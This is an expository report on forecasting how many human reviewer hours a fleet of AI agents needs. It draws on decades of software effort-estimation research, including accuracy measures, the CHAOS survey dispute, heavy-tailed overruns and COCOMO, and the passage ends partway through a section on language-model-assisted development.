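# Estimating how much human review capacity a fleet of AI agents needs

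## What review capacity is and what an estimate must predict

Review capacity is the number of hours of competent human review that an organization can supply in a given period. Organizations that run AI agents need it because agents make mistakes that a person has to find, and they usually have to decide how much they need early. A team that plans to start thirty or forty agents next month must tell its manager this month how many reviewer hours to set aside. The team knows which model it will run, what tasks it will assign and what the agents may do without asking, but it has not yet seen them work. It is an open question how well anyone can predict the hours from those settings alone. The longest relevant record comes from the older problem of forecasting how much effort software projects take.

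An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise such systems, and excluded software that only completes code while a programmer types. A fleet is all the agents one organization runs at the same time. Configuration features are what the operator sets before an agent runs: its model, task type, tools, permissions, approval rules and number of parallel copies.

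*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the software around it that handles memory, tools and approvals (the "harness"), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the commands available to a model can change its results even if the model stays the same. So a forecast of review hours based only on the model's name leaves out much of what affects the work.

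Review is a person's examination of an agent's proposed action or finished work, ending in approval, correction or rejection. A person can review a single action before the agent takes it, such as deleting a file, check finished work before anyone relies on it, or audit a sample of work already in use. The developers in the interviews talked most about checking finished work and rarely watched an agent while it ran. They also spent time before the run writing instructions and agreeing on a plan, partly to save themselves review later. A budget for reviewers will not cover that preparation, because it is not review.

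Most of the available data concern code, where review has a standard form. A programmer submits a proposed change to shared code as a pull request (Meta calls it a diff). A colleague reads it, comments, and either approves it or sends it back. The change joins the shared code only after approval. Agents now submit pull requests too.

### The arithmetic of review demand

Review demand is the hours of review that a fleet's work calls for in a given period. It comes from a multiplication and an addition:

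review hours = (number of outputs × escalation rate × minutes per review ÷ 60) + rework

The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions or outputs that go to a person. Rework is human time spent on work that a reviewer sent back, including the second review. If 25 coding agents each produce 8 changes a day and a person spends 12 minutes reviewing every change, review takes 25 × 8 × 100% × 12 minutes = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours a day before rework. That requires five people who each spend a full eight-hour day reviewing code.

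Rework can add a good deal of review time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt they had to review the whole output again after each fix, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. If reviewers send back a quarter of the changes they see in each round, and every review takes the same 12 minutes, the total rises from 40 hours a day to about 53, or 40 ÷ (1 − 0.25).

The operator sets the number of agents and the rule for escalation. The estimator must predict how much each agent will produce, how long each review will take and how much work will come back for another review. Errors in these predictions compound. An estimator who underestimates both output and review time by 30% has allowed for only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the first-round demand.

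The escalation rate is hard to predict because the operator only partly controls it. A rule that a person reviews everything sets the rate at 100%. But *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two sources of review: checkpoints that the operator writes into the specification, and requests that arise while the agents run, for instance when the software coordinating them detects unusual behavior or rising cost. An operator can write the condition for a runtime request in advance and still not know how often the agents will meet it.

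*READY or Not* (2026) instead starts with the reliability that a workflow requires. It runs the agent on representative cases and uses the results to estimate the reliability and cost of several oversight policies. The operator then picks the cheapest policy that reaches the required reliability. This is probably a sounder way to choose an escalation rule than guessing, but it needs trial runs, so it isn't a forecast from configuration features alone.

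Utilization is review demand divided by review capacity. A team with 50 reviewer hours a day and 40 hours of daily demand has a utilization of 80%. As utilization approaches 100%, finished work tends to wait longer for review.

### Hours spent and hours needed

The 12 minutes in the example could be either the time reviewers actually take or the time a competent reviewer would need to catch the errors that matter. These can differ widely. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read the log but only a few seconds to read the answer.

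Whether anyone needs that half hour depends on which errors matter. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The figures fell within the accepted tolerance, and a reviewer who looked only at the output would have passed them. When the team traced the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A reader who only wants the number might not care, but the laboratory could not use the result as science, and it took a longer kind of review to find the error.

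Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers make this trade, settling for efficient review over perfect review, for example by taking passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstration prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at one company, so the interviews cannot show how common either habit is, but they do show that minutes per review can vary widely with the stakes of the task.

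Records show the hours reviewers spent, which may be fewer than the work needed. If a team has 20 reviewer hours for work that needs 40, it will log about 20, and an estimate of 20 will look exact. Software projects have the same problem. *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold) describes a project of about 40 people in which changes to one system ran two weeks late. By cutting testing, the team still delivered everything on time and on budget, so a survey would have recorded a good estimate.

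Measuring the hours needed requires a deliberate test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad outputs in the work reviewers see and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch a smaller share as approvals per hour rise, the hours spent have dropped below the hours needed. The paper also advises setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organization slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

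### Estimates, targets and budgets

An estimate is a prediction, while a target is what the organization would like. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, McConnell warns that executives who ask for an estimate often want a plan to meet a target. One of McConnell's examples of a target is a spending limit, where a release must cost no more than $2 million because no more money is available. A budget here means the amount an organization sets aside, often the estimate plus a margin for risk. For a fleet, "reviewers will need about 53 hours a day" is an estimate, "we want to manage with four reviewers" is a target, and "we have reserved 60 hours" is a budget.

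People mix these up even when asked not to. Grimstad and colleagues asked a Norwegian software company for the most likely effort on each of 32 projects. Only six of the answers were clearly estimates of most likely effort. Another 17 typically included a risk margin or reflected the price agreed with the customer. Projects with the first kind of estimate overran by 11% on average, and those with the second kind came in 8% under. Once the researchers removed the margins, the two groups were about equally accurate.

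Even an honest prediction can mean several things, because the possible effort spans a range, usually with a long tail on the high side. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen asked 423 developers what they had meant by the estimates they had just given. Of these, 37% meant the effort needed if few or no serious problems arose, 27% the most likely effort, 5% the figure they were as likely to exceed as not, and 9% a figure they were unlikely to exceed. The rest could not say or meant something else.

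The difference matters for a fleet because total demand is the number of reviews times the *mean* time per review. Jørgensen's *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias* describes a hypothetical project with a most likely effort of 162 hours, a median of 209 and a mean of 236. If review times had that shape, a planner who multiplied the most likely time by the number of reviews would provide 31% too little review time, even with an accurate estimate of the most likely time.

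### How to measure accuracy

Four measures recur in the research:

- Relative error is the gap between actual and estimated effort, divided by the actual effort. If reviewers needed 50 hours and the estimate was 40, the relative error is 20%.
- The share of estimates within 25% of actual counts how often the relative error stays at or below that mark. If 12 of 20 weekly estimates do, the share is 60%.
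- Bias is the average tendency of estimates to fall too low or too high. If three estimates of 40 hours meet actual figures of 45, 50 and 55, the actual hours run 25% above the estimates on average, a bias toward too little.
- The hit rate is the share of stated ranges that turn out to contain the actual value. In an example from Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, a developer gives ranges for 100 tasks and 68 of them contain the actual effort, a hit rate of 68%. If the developer was 90% confident in each range, that is overconfidence.

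None of these is enough alone. Estimates that run 30% high one week and 30% low the next can have almost no bias and still be poor. A 90% hit rate is easy to reach with ranges too wide to use for planning. An often-repeated standard is that a good method should put 75% of its estimates within 25% of the actual value. In *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software*, Jørgensen checked the publication usually cited for this standard and found no evidence for the number.

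The average relative error can make estimates that are too low look better than they are. An underestimate can never be off by more than 100%, since the lowest possible estimate is zero, but an overestimate can be off by any percentage. *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012) gives an example with two projects. One takes 10 units of effort against an estimate of 100, and the other takes 100 against an estimate of 10. Both estimates miss by 90 units, yet the relative errors are 900% and 90%.

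The same effect occurs with review estimates. Suppose half of all reviews take 10 minutes and half take 40, for a mean of 25. An estimator who always says 25 is off by 150% on the short reviews and 37.5% on the long ones, an average of about 94%. An estimator who always says 10 is off by 0% and 75%, an average of 37.5%. The second estimator has a much lower average percentage error but provides only two fifths of the hours required.

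Researchers have argued for years over how much damage this did. *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) showed that MMRE, the mean magnitude of relative error, fails to select the best forecasting model, and called the conclusions of the previous 15 to 25 years unreliable. In *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl defend the measure for estimates of the most likely effort, but not for estimates of the median. Their defence does little to justify using it for review planning, which needs estimates of the mean.

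Shepperd and MacDonell propose a replacement called standardised accuracy. It compares a method's average absolute error, in hours, with the average absolute error from guessing, where each guess is the actual effort of another project chosen at random. If guessing is off by 20 hours on average and the method is off by 15, the method's standardised accuracy is 25%. They rescored two methods from an earlier comparison, and both scored below zero, which means they did worse than guessing.

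### How far the comparison with software projects holds

Review effort is hard to forecast for much the same reasons as software effort. Both are skilled mental work, and someone has to estimate them before knowing the size of the job. A fleet's planner does not know how long or complicated the agents' changes will be, just as a project manager does not know what the finished program will contain. In either case, people can also change the work to fit the forecast, as happened when the project's team cut its testing.

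Review work is more repetitive than software projects. A software company completes a limited number of projects, each different from the last, and often keeps poor records of them. Jørgensen and colleagues searched more than 100 projects at six organizations for cases where they could compare developers' effort ranges with the effort actually spent on each activity, and found three. The 25 agents in the example above would produce 1,000 changes in a five-day week, many of them similar. A code review system can record when each change arrived and when someone approved it, so a team could correct a bad first estimate within a month.

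That advantage has limits. The log records the hours reviewers spent, so if the first budget made them rush, the logged hours will reflect that. And if Zhu and Cai are right that we should study the whole configured system, then a new model or wider permissions create a different system, and some of the accumulated data no longer describe the one in use.

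## How past software projects compared with their estimates

Researchers have compared software estimates with results since the early 1980s, mostly by asking managers. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003), Moløkken and Jørgensen gathered ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60% to 80% of projects overran their budget, their schedule or both, and that the average overrun in effort and cost was probably 30% to 40%. In the two surveys that counted projects finishing under budget, these made up 10% and 14% of projects.

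Estimates did not visibly become more accurate between 1984 and 1992. A 1984 survey found a typical cost overrun of 34%, and surveys from 1988 and 1992 both found 33%. The surveys covered different companies, so a modest change could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one. Survey results differ on whether larger projects overrun more often. In a Dutch survey, 28% of all projects overran by 10% or more, while 55% of those above 200 person-months overran by more than 10%. The 1984 survey found overruns equally likely in small, medium and large projects.

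None of the ten surveys used a random sample, and the reported response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Most relied on managers to describe their own projects. Moløkken and Jørgensen thought managers might under-report overruns and blame customers too often, so the real overruns may have been somewhat larger.

### The dispute over the CHAOS figure

A figure from the Standish Group, a consultancy, led many people in the industry to believe that overruns were far larger than 30% or 40%. The *Chaos Report* (2014) reprints the 1994 survey of 365 IT executives that produced the figure. In the survey, 16.2% of projects were successful, meaning that they met their budget, deadline and specification. Another 31.1% were cancelled, and the remaining 52.7% were "challenged", meaning late, over budget and short of features. The challenged projects reportedly cost 189% of their original estimates. A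 few pages later, however, the report gives 189% as the average for challenged and cancelled projects together, and the next sentence describes similar figures for large, medium and small companies as "cost overrun" rather than total cost.

A project that costs 189% of a $1 million estimate costs $1.89 million, but one with a 189% overrun costs $2.89 million. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken checked 50 web documents that cited the 189% figure. Half treated it as the overrun, and half as the total cost relative to the estimate. The Standish Group itself later treated it as the overrun.

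The original report's table of overruns supports the smaller average. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from the table and got close to 89%. In the table, about 77% of projects overran by 100% or less, and only 4.4% overran by more than 400%. Even if every other project had the largest overrun in its band, that 4.4% would have to overrun by more than 1,900% on average for the overall average to reach 189%.

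Even 89% is nearly three times what other surveys of the period found. Jørgensen and Moløkken had to guess why, because the Standish Group told them that explaining its method would be like giving its business away. The questionnaire may have had no way to record a project that finished under budget. The average also leaves out successful projects, though there were too few of these to explain the difference. The sample is probably the bigger problem. According to a later Standish publication, the group had contacted a random sample of executives, "asking them to share failure stories".

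The figure then fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. It is hard to believe that a whole industry halved its overruns between 1996 and 1998. The first drop, in 1996, also worried the Standish Group's founder, Jim Johnson. InfoQ reported that the 1996 survey went unpublished while he and colleagues investigated why overruns had fallen when the share of failed projects had risen from 31% to 40%.

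The 189% figure is therefore no use as a baseline, though people have used it as one. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project report that excused a 146% overrun because the industry average was worse. The 2000 and 2002 figures are more usable because, after adjusting for how Standish measured overruns, they fit the roughly 30% that other surveys found. The 1994 report also contains many examples of cancelled projects and missing features, but they don't show how common those problems were.

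### The heavy tail

Larger sets of project records show that a minority of projects can account for an average overrun of about 30%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, analyzed 1,471 IT projects with an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six had a very large overrun, averaging 200%. Those projects add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five sixths, taken together, must have come in slightly under budget.

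*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US federal agencies and half from companies. It compares estimated and actual cost for 4,677 of them. The median project cost about what its estimate predicted, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate. In the worst case, a small workflow customization with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. The size of overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years.

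In this sample, 495 projects, about 11%, cost more than twice their estimate. (The paper gives 26.5%, which appears to be a share of only those projects that overran.) Beyond that point the overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. With the fitted exponent, about 41% of the projects that pass twice their estimate also pass four times, and about 41% of those pass eight times. If overruns followed a bell curve, the share of projects remaining would shrink much faster with each doubling. The researchers had effort figures for only 158 projects, and among these, larger overruns became rarer somewhat faster. About a third of the projects that passed 1.5 times their estimated effort would also pass three times.

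One large overrun can raise the average for a whole group of projects. In an invented example, ten projects are each estimated at 100 hours. Nine of them take 85, 90, 95, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 120 hours, a total of 900. The tenth runs into trouble and takes 400. Together the ten take 1,300 hours, so the average overrun is 30%, the same as in the old surveys. Yet the median project takes 100 hours, and the overrun closest to 30% is 20%.

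Suppose ten projects are each estimated at 100 hours, and nine take 100 hours while the tenth takes 400. The average overrun is 30%, but adding 30% to every estimate gives the first nine projects a total of 270 hours more than they need and leaves the tenth 270 hours short. The allowance works only if all ten projects share one pool of hours, so that the tenth can use what the others don't need. The 30% figure also depends entirely on the tenth project. The average overrun would have been zero if that project had taken 100 hours, and 70% if it had taken 800. *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation* (Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery, 2008) found that a company's usable history typically covered no more than ten projects. One company had data on about 600, but with so many gaps and inconsistencies that they were practically useless for estimation.

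Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns take this shape because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components, about half of them unconnected and one connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran and passed the same overrun to the components connected to it, which passed it on in turn. The total overruns had a power-law tail. The simulation shows that dependence between components could produce such a tail, but it is weak evidence that this happens in real projects. The researchers let the first component overrun by as much as 280 times its cost, to match the worst project in their data, so extreme overruns were partly an input to the model. They also did not test the mechanism on real projects.

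Flyvbjerg, Budzier and three co-authors later compared IT with 22 other kinds of project in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), and IT had the fattest tail. Percival summarizes the figures in *When IT Projects Go Wild*. Of 5,360 IT projects, 41% went over budget, which is better than most other kinds of project. But 18% went more than 50% over, and these overran by 453% on average. Even if the other projects' overruns averaged zero, the average across the whole sample would be about 80%. The sample is almost the same size as the one from 2022 and probably contains many of the same projects, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

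The 2025 paper also concludes that the mean cost of IT projects is infinite. This describes the curve the researchers fitted, in which the average never settles because larger samples keep including new worst cases that raise it. In the 2022 analysis, the mean was finite for the tail as a whole and infinite only further out, so the result depends on where one starts measuring the tail. Actual costs are also limited, because organizations stop paying at some point. Still, either result is a good reason to distrust an average from a few dozen projects.

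### The cone of uncertainty

Planners often expect estimates to improve as the work proceeds. This is usually illustrated with the "cone of uncertainty", a chart on which the range of likely error is wide at the start of a project and narrows toward the end. The chart comes from a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, and McConnell later made it popular. At the widest point, the actual figure can be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times as much, so work estimated at 40 hours could take between 10 and 160.

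These ranges were subjective, as Boehm explains in a footnote quoted in *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a book chapter on the history of the chart. He meant them as a judgment that estimates would fall within a factor of four, in either direction, 80% of the time. *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), a white paper from McConnell's firm, Construx, instead presents them as the errors found in the work of skilled estimators.

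Some of the narrowing is simple arithmetic. Once a team has spent 80 hours on a job estimated at 100, the total can't be less than 80, so the team can predict it more closely even if it has learned nothing new about the remaining work. Someone who has to find staff for next month needs to know how much work remains.

Construx warns that project leaders must take specific steps to narrow the uncertainty further, and advises organizations to hold off on commitments until they have. But according to *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010), teams do little to recalibrate an estimate once they have made it. Khatibi and Ibrahim (2012), in *Efficient Indicators to Evaluate the Status of Software Development Effort Estimation*, cite an older survey in which 77% of projects made an estimate at the outset, when they knew least, compared with 51% during requirements analysis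 and 48% during design.

This is evidence that people neglect their estimates, but it doesn't track how the error changes over the life of a project. It does suggest that a team has to re-estimate on purpose. In a doctoral thesis, Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that flexible methods, in which a team builds and delivers software in small steps, may reduce effort overruns. One plausible reason is that such a team has to reassess the remaining work every few weeks.

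### What project records leave out

Every figure so far compares an estimate with the project as delivered, which may differ from the project as estimated. The executives in the 1994 Standish survey reported that challenged projects shipped with an average of 61% of their planned features. Trendowicz and colleagues observe that when an estimate is too low, companies cut functions and quality to fit the plan, as the team in the earlier example did with its testing. When an estimate is too high, the work tends to expand to use up the budget. If a team estimates 130 hours for work that needs 100 and spends all 130, the records will show no estimation error.

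Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out cancelled projects because organizations rarely track what such projects finally cost. Jørgensen estimates in *How to identify risky IT projects* that 10% to 20% of IT projects never finish, or finish with little or no benefit to the client. Since organizations tend to cancel projects that are in serious trouble, the true tail is probably fatter than the recorded one. The companies in the sample may also have been better than average at managing projects, since only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to share data.

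Some organizations choose the estimate most likely to win the contract. In the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 8% of Dutch organizations and 16% of those in New Zealand said they used this method, called "price-to-win". Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that it is more common than managers admit. They also describe projects in which management found a realistic estimate too high and pressed the estimators to lower it. The records of such projects show a large estimation error, although the original estimate may have been right.

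Competitive bidding produces overruns even if nobody is dishonest or optimistic. If ten suppliers estimate the same job with random errors and the client picks the cheapest, that supplier is likely to be the one that underestimated most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Jørgensen tested it by having 20 developers estimate and then complete the same five tasks, and found that the lower the selected estimate, the greater the risk of an overrun.

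Most projects in the older surveys overran, while overruns and underruns were about equally common in the newer data from Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The difference may come from different definitions of an estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took their estimates from the final business case, after negotiation and sometimes with a contingency of up to 15%, while some of the surveys may have used earlier figures. In both sets of data, projects as a group cost more than their estimates.

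### What carries over to review hours

The newest data do not yet cover AI agents. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a nonprofit that has collected data on software projects for almost three decades, has no category for AI projects in its questionnaire. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects* (ISBSG, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet separate these projects from the rest of ISBSG's data well enough to compare their productivity. Even if someone could, the records would cover building AI software, and a planner needs records of reviewing agents' output. For a first estimate, the older project data are still the closest substitute among broad industry records.

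Past software projects suggest that an early estimate of total review hours will probably be too low, perhaps by a lot, and that the shortfall may come from a small number of reviews. Jørgensen shows that heavy tails also occur among the tasks within a project. In one project, developers overestimated more than half of the tasks but still underestimated the total by 15%. A planner could make the same mistake by checking a few typical reviews, finding that each took about as long as expected, and concluding that the budget is large enough.

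The earlier fleet's 1,000 changes a week take 200 hours of first-round review at 12 minutes each. Suppose 990 of them take 12 minutes, but the other ten are so complicated that they take eight hours each. The total rises to 278 hours, 39% more than planned, even though the estimate was right for 99% of the reviews.

Large overruns may well be rarer for a fleet's review work than for large IT projects, because reviewers can handle many changes separately. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares types of project that rely on repeated, standard modules with all other types. It found that 8.3% of the modular projects ran more than 50% over budget, against 18.7% of the others. Small changes to unrelated programs resemble the modular projects, but changes to one shared program don't, because they can depend on each other. If 50 changes call the same function and a reviewer finds that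 the function is wrong, all 50 may need a second review in the same week.

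## How well effort can be predicted from features known in advance

Most of the estimates behind those overruns came from people's judgment. Researchers have long tried to replace judgment with a formula, which they fit to the features and effort of finished projects and then apply to new ones. *Software development cost estimation approaches* (Boehm et al.) traces serious work on this to a 1965 study of 104 attributes of 169 software projects. Predicting review hours from an agent's configuration would be the same exercise with different features, so tests of these formulas are its closest precedent.

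### COCOMO

The best-known formula is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a complaint from 1976. A manager at the engineering company TRW had just signed proposals with software budgets of over $50 million each, and nobody could explain why the figure was $50 million rather than $30 million or $100 million.

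The current version, COCOMO II, dates from 2000 and draws on 161 projects. It works in four steps:

1. Take the size of the program in thousands of lines of code.
2. Raise the size to a power, usually a little above 1. The exponent depends on five ratings, such as how familiar the team is with this kind of software. With average ratings it is 1.10.
3. Multiply by 2.94. This gives the effort for an otherwise average project, in person-months of 152 hours.
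4. Multiply by 17 further numbers that describe the product, the staff, the tools and the schedule. An average rating counts as 1, a rating that makes the work harder counts as more than 1, and one that makes it easier counts as less.

In short:

effort = a × size^b × product of the multipliers

A program of 10,000 lines with average ratings throughout would need an estimated 2.94 × 10^1.10, or about 37, person-months. If the program is unusually complex (a multiplier of 1.17) and the programmers are less capable than average (1.15), the estimate rises to 37 × 1.17 × 1.15, or about 50 person-months (roughly 7,600 hours). A program twice as long would need 2.14 times the effort, because the exponent makes effort grow faster than program length.

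The ratings can matter as much as the size. Menzies and colleagues calculated that, for 10,000 lines, the formula gives less than 2 person-months if every rating is as favorable as possible and about 2,600 if every rating is as bad as possible. Real projects are unlikely to be at either extreme. Still, the number of lines alone is a fairly weak guide to effort, and nobody knows that number at the start of a project.

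### Function points

Function points, devised by Allan Albrecht of IBM, measure size from the requirements, so an estimator can count them earlier. The estimator lists the inputs, outputs, queries and data files the program will need and gives each a standard weight. At average complexity, an input counts as 4 points, an output as 5 and a file that the program maintains as 10. A small booking system with 10 inputs, 6 outputs and 4 files of average complexity would have 40 + 30 + 40 = 110 function points.

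The estimator divides size by a productivity rate to get effort. A team that builds 10 function points per person-month would need 11 person-months for the booking system. The US Government Accountability Office's *Estimating Software Development Effort* describes this method and recommends taking the rate from records of a similar application. An estimator without such records can use an industry benchmark, but the estimate will be more uncertain.

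Shape of Code's blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) points out that AI changes the cost of building each function point but not how function points are counted, which published standards fix. Similarly, a fleet's planner can count the function points in next month's tasks, but won't know how many minutes of review each one takes until reviewers have worked through some of those tasks.

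### Why formulas need local data

Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested COCOMO, Albrecht's function point model and two commercial models, SLIM and ESTIMACS, outside the settings where they originated. The test used 15 finished projects from a consulting firm, averaging about 200,000 lines each and most of them written in the business language COBOL.

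With their original constants, the models had average errors between 85% and 772%, many of them between 500% and 600%. Since an underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, averages that large must come mostly from estimates several times too high. A company that relied on these estimates would have budgeted for far more people than it needed.

Kemerer then calibrated the models by fitting a line relating each one's estimates to the actual effort. This corrects consistent errors, such as a formula always giving five times the true figure. After calibration, the best model accounted for 88% of the variation in effort between projects. So the formulas had distinguished large projects from small ones fairly well, even though their estimates in months were badly wrong.

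The 88% somewhat overstates how well the models predict effort. Kemerer tested each fitted line on the same 15 projects used to fit it. He also gave COCOMO and SLIM counts of lines of code taken after the projects had ended, which are much more accurate than any count an estimator could make at the start. After calibration, these two models fitted the data better than function points and ESTIMACS, which use information available earlier. Before calibration they fitted it worse, probably because function points and ESTIMACS were developed in business data processing, the same kind of work as the test projects.

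Studies disagree on whether a company needs its own data to calibrate an effort model. In *Cross versus Within-Company Cost Estimation Studies*, Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos (2007) found seven independent comparisons of models built from one company's projects with models built from other companies' projects. The models built from other companies' projects were just as good in three comparisons and significantly worse in four. In *Comparing Local and Global Software Effort Estimation Models*, MacDonell and Shepperd (2007) separately reviewed ten studies and also found that the results did not agree.

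In Kitchenham and colleagues' review, a company's own data predicted effort better than other companies' data in every study that had fewer than 20 projects from the single company and used "leave-one-out" testing. In such tests, researchers predict each project from all the company's other projects, including later ones. A real planner doesn't yet have data from later projects, so these studies probably overstate the advantage of own data somewhat.

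A company starting its first fleet has no review records of its own, and it cannot reliably tell from this research whether another company's figures will apply to its fleet. It won't need to rely on those figures for long, because the fleet will soon produce records.

### Experts against formulas

In the survey by Trendowicz and colleagues, nine of ten software companies relied on human judgment rather than formulas. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviews 16 studies that compared expert judgment with models. Experts were more accurate on average in ten of them and models in six. The six field studies, which covered the most projects, split three to three, with no large differences in accuracy.

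Experts compare better with formulas at estimating software effort than at making predictions in most other fields. Reviews of clinical judgment going back to Paul Meehl's in 1954 found that simple statistical rules nearly always matched or beat psychologists and doctors. Jørgensen suggests two reasons why software might differ. The biology behind a diagnosis is fairly stable, whereas programming tools and methods keep changing, so a formula goes out of date. Experts also know things that a formula leaves out, such as that one of the developers has just done a nearly identical job.

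The second reason can't be the whole explanation. In four of the studies, experts and models had the same information, and the experts were still more accurate in three. People who believe in an estimate may also work to meet it, which would make the experts look more accurate than they were.

Calibration also mattered when models were compared with experts. Models built only from the organization's own data, or from similar projects, were more accurate than the average expert in four studies and less accurate in two, with mixed results in three. Models with general-purpose constants were more accurate in one study and less accurate in four, with mixed results in one.

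The choice of expert may matter more than the choice between experts and models. In both studies that allowed individual experts to be compared, every model was less accurate than the best expert and more accurate than the worst. A planner usually doesn't know in advance who the best estimator is. In the four studies that combined experts' estimates with models' estimates, the combination was about as accurate as the best single method, so averaging is an easy precaution.

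### Newer methods and simple baselines

By 2007, Jørgensen had counted 184 journal papers that introduced and evaluated formal models for estimating software effort. Menzies and colleagues tested whether some of the later methods had improved on COCOMO, using four collections of finished projects dating from 1970 to 2010. COCOMO II kept its constants from 2000, while the other methods predicted a project's effort from the remaining projects in the same collection.

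Their scores turn Shepperd and MacDonell's standardised accuracy around, so lower is better and 100% is no better than guessing. The median scores in one comparison were as follows:

| Collection | Projects | COCOMO II | Regression tree | Most similar project | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, to 2010 | 17 | 34% | 46% | 49% | 90% |
| COCOMO, to 2005 | 93 | 13% | 14% | 22% | 94% |
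| NASA, to 1993 | 92 | 15% | 34% | 33% | 53% |
| Boehm's 1981 book | 63 | 3% | 13% | 30% | 75% |

No method outperformed COCOMO II by more than a trivial margin. Two newer methods that discard noisy data did no better, and on the newest NASA projects they scored 87% and 100%. COCOMO II also beat estimates based only on lines of code in three of the four collections. In the fourth, which had 17 projects, the difference was too uncertain to show which was better.

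Boehm was one of the paper's authors. The 3% in the last row is suspiciously good because COCOMO's developers had used those projects to build it. The other three collections weren't used to build COCOMO II, so they are better evidence. But all four describe finished projects, with the size known and the ratings filled in, so the results show that a simple formula works well with good measurements, but not how well it works with an early guess at size. Menzies and colleagues conclude that how an organization collects its data matters more than which method it applies to the data.

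Predicting the median effort of past tasks for every new task is a harder baseline to beat than guessing, and it requires no information about the new task. If a method that uses a task's features can't beat the median, those features have added nothing useful. Suppose five reviews take 5, 8, 10, 12 and 65 minutes. Predicting the median of 10 minutes each time gives an average error of 12.8 minutes, and no other single number gives a lower one. Predicting the mean of 20 minutes gives an average error of 18 minutes. A budget still has to use the mean, which here is twice the median.

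Deep-SE, a well-known model, failed this test. It is a neural network that reads the title and description of a programming task and predicts its story points, the relative units in which many teams rate effort. Its developers, Choetkiertikul and colleagues, however, tested it in 2019 on 23,313 tasks from 16 open-source projects and reported a lower error than predicting the mean or the median on every project.

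Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, repeated the test with the same data and code, and traced the different results largely to a probable mistake in how the original study had calculated the baselines' errors. After they corrected it, Deep-SE had a lower error than the median baseline on only 8 of the 16 projects, and the difference was statistically significant on 4. They then tested it on a larger set of 31,960 tasks from 26 projects, some of which overlapped with the first set. Deep-SE did better than the median on 10 projects, worse on 11 and equally well on 5. Across both sets, its advantage over the median was statistically significant in 8 of 42 cases.

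Tawosi and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT2SP, a later model whose developers had reported errors 6% to 47% lower than Deep-SE's within projects. Its code also miscalculated the error. With the mistake fixed, GPT2SP beat the median significantly on 3 of 16 projects.

*Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate story points without training on past tasks, and finds that accuracy improves when the model is first given examples in which developers judged which of two tasks needs more effort. Malik, Hamid and Saleem (2026), in *A hybrid deep learning model for user story effort estimation*, report an average error of 0.65 story points, lower than the other machine-learning methods they tried. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the error from always predicting the median on the same tasks, which would be about as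 low if nearly all of them had 1 or 2 points.

Story points are also a poor stand-in for hours because they are people's estimates. A model that predicted them perfectly would only reproduce what the team expected. Shape of Code adds that the story-point datasets are small, lack much of the information the estimators had, and record estimates from before language models changed the work.

### Effort when a language model does the work

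*Hybrid intelligence effort for software effort estimation in LLM assisted development* (Alaswad, Poovammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment on what takes up people's time when a language model writes much of the code. The experiment involved 22 developers, 110 real-world tasks and three language models. It compared traditional measures, such as story points, with measures of how developers interacted with the model and oversaw its output.

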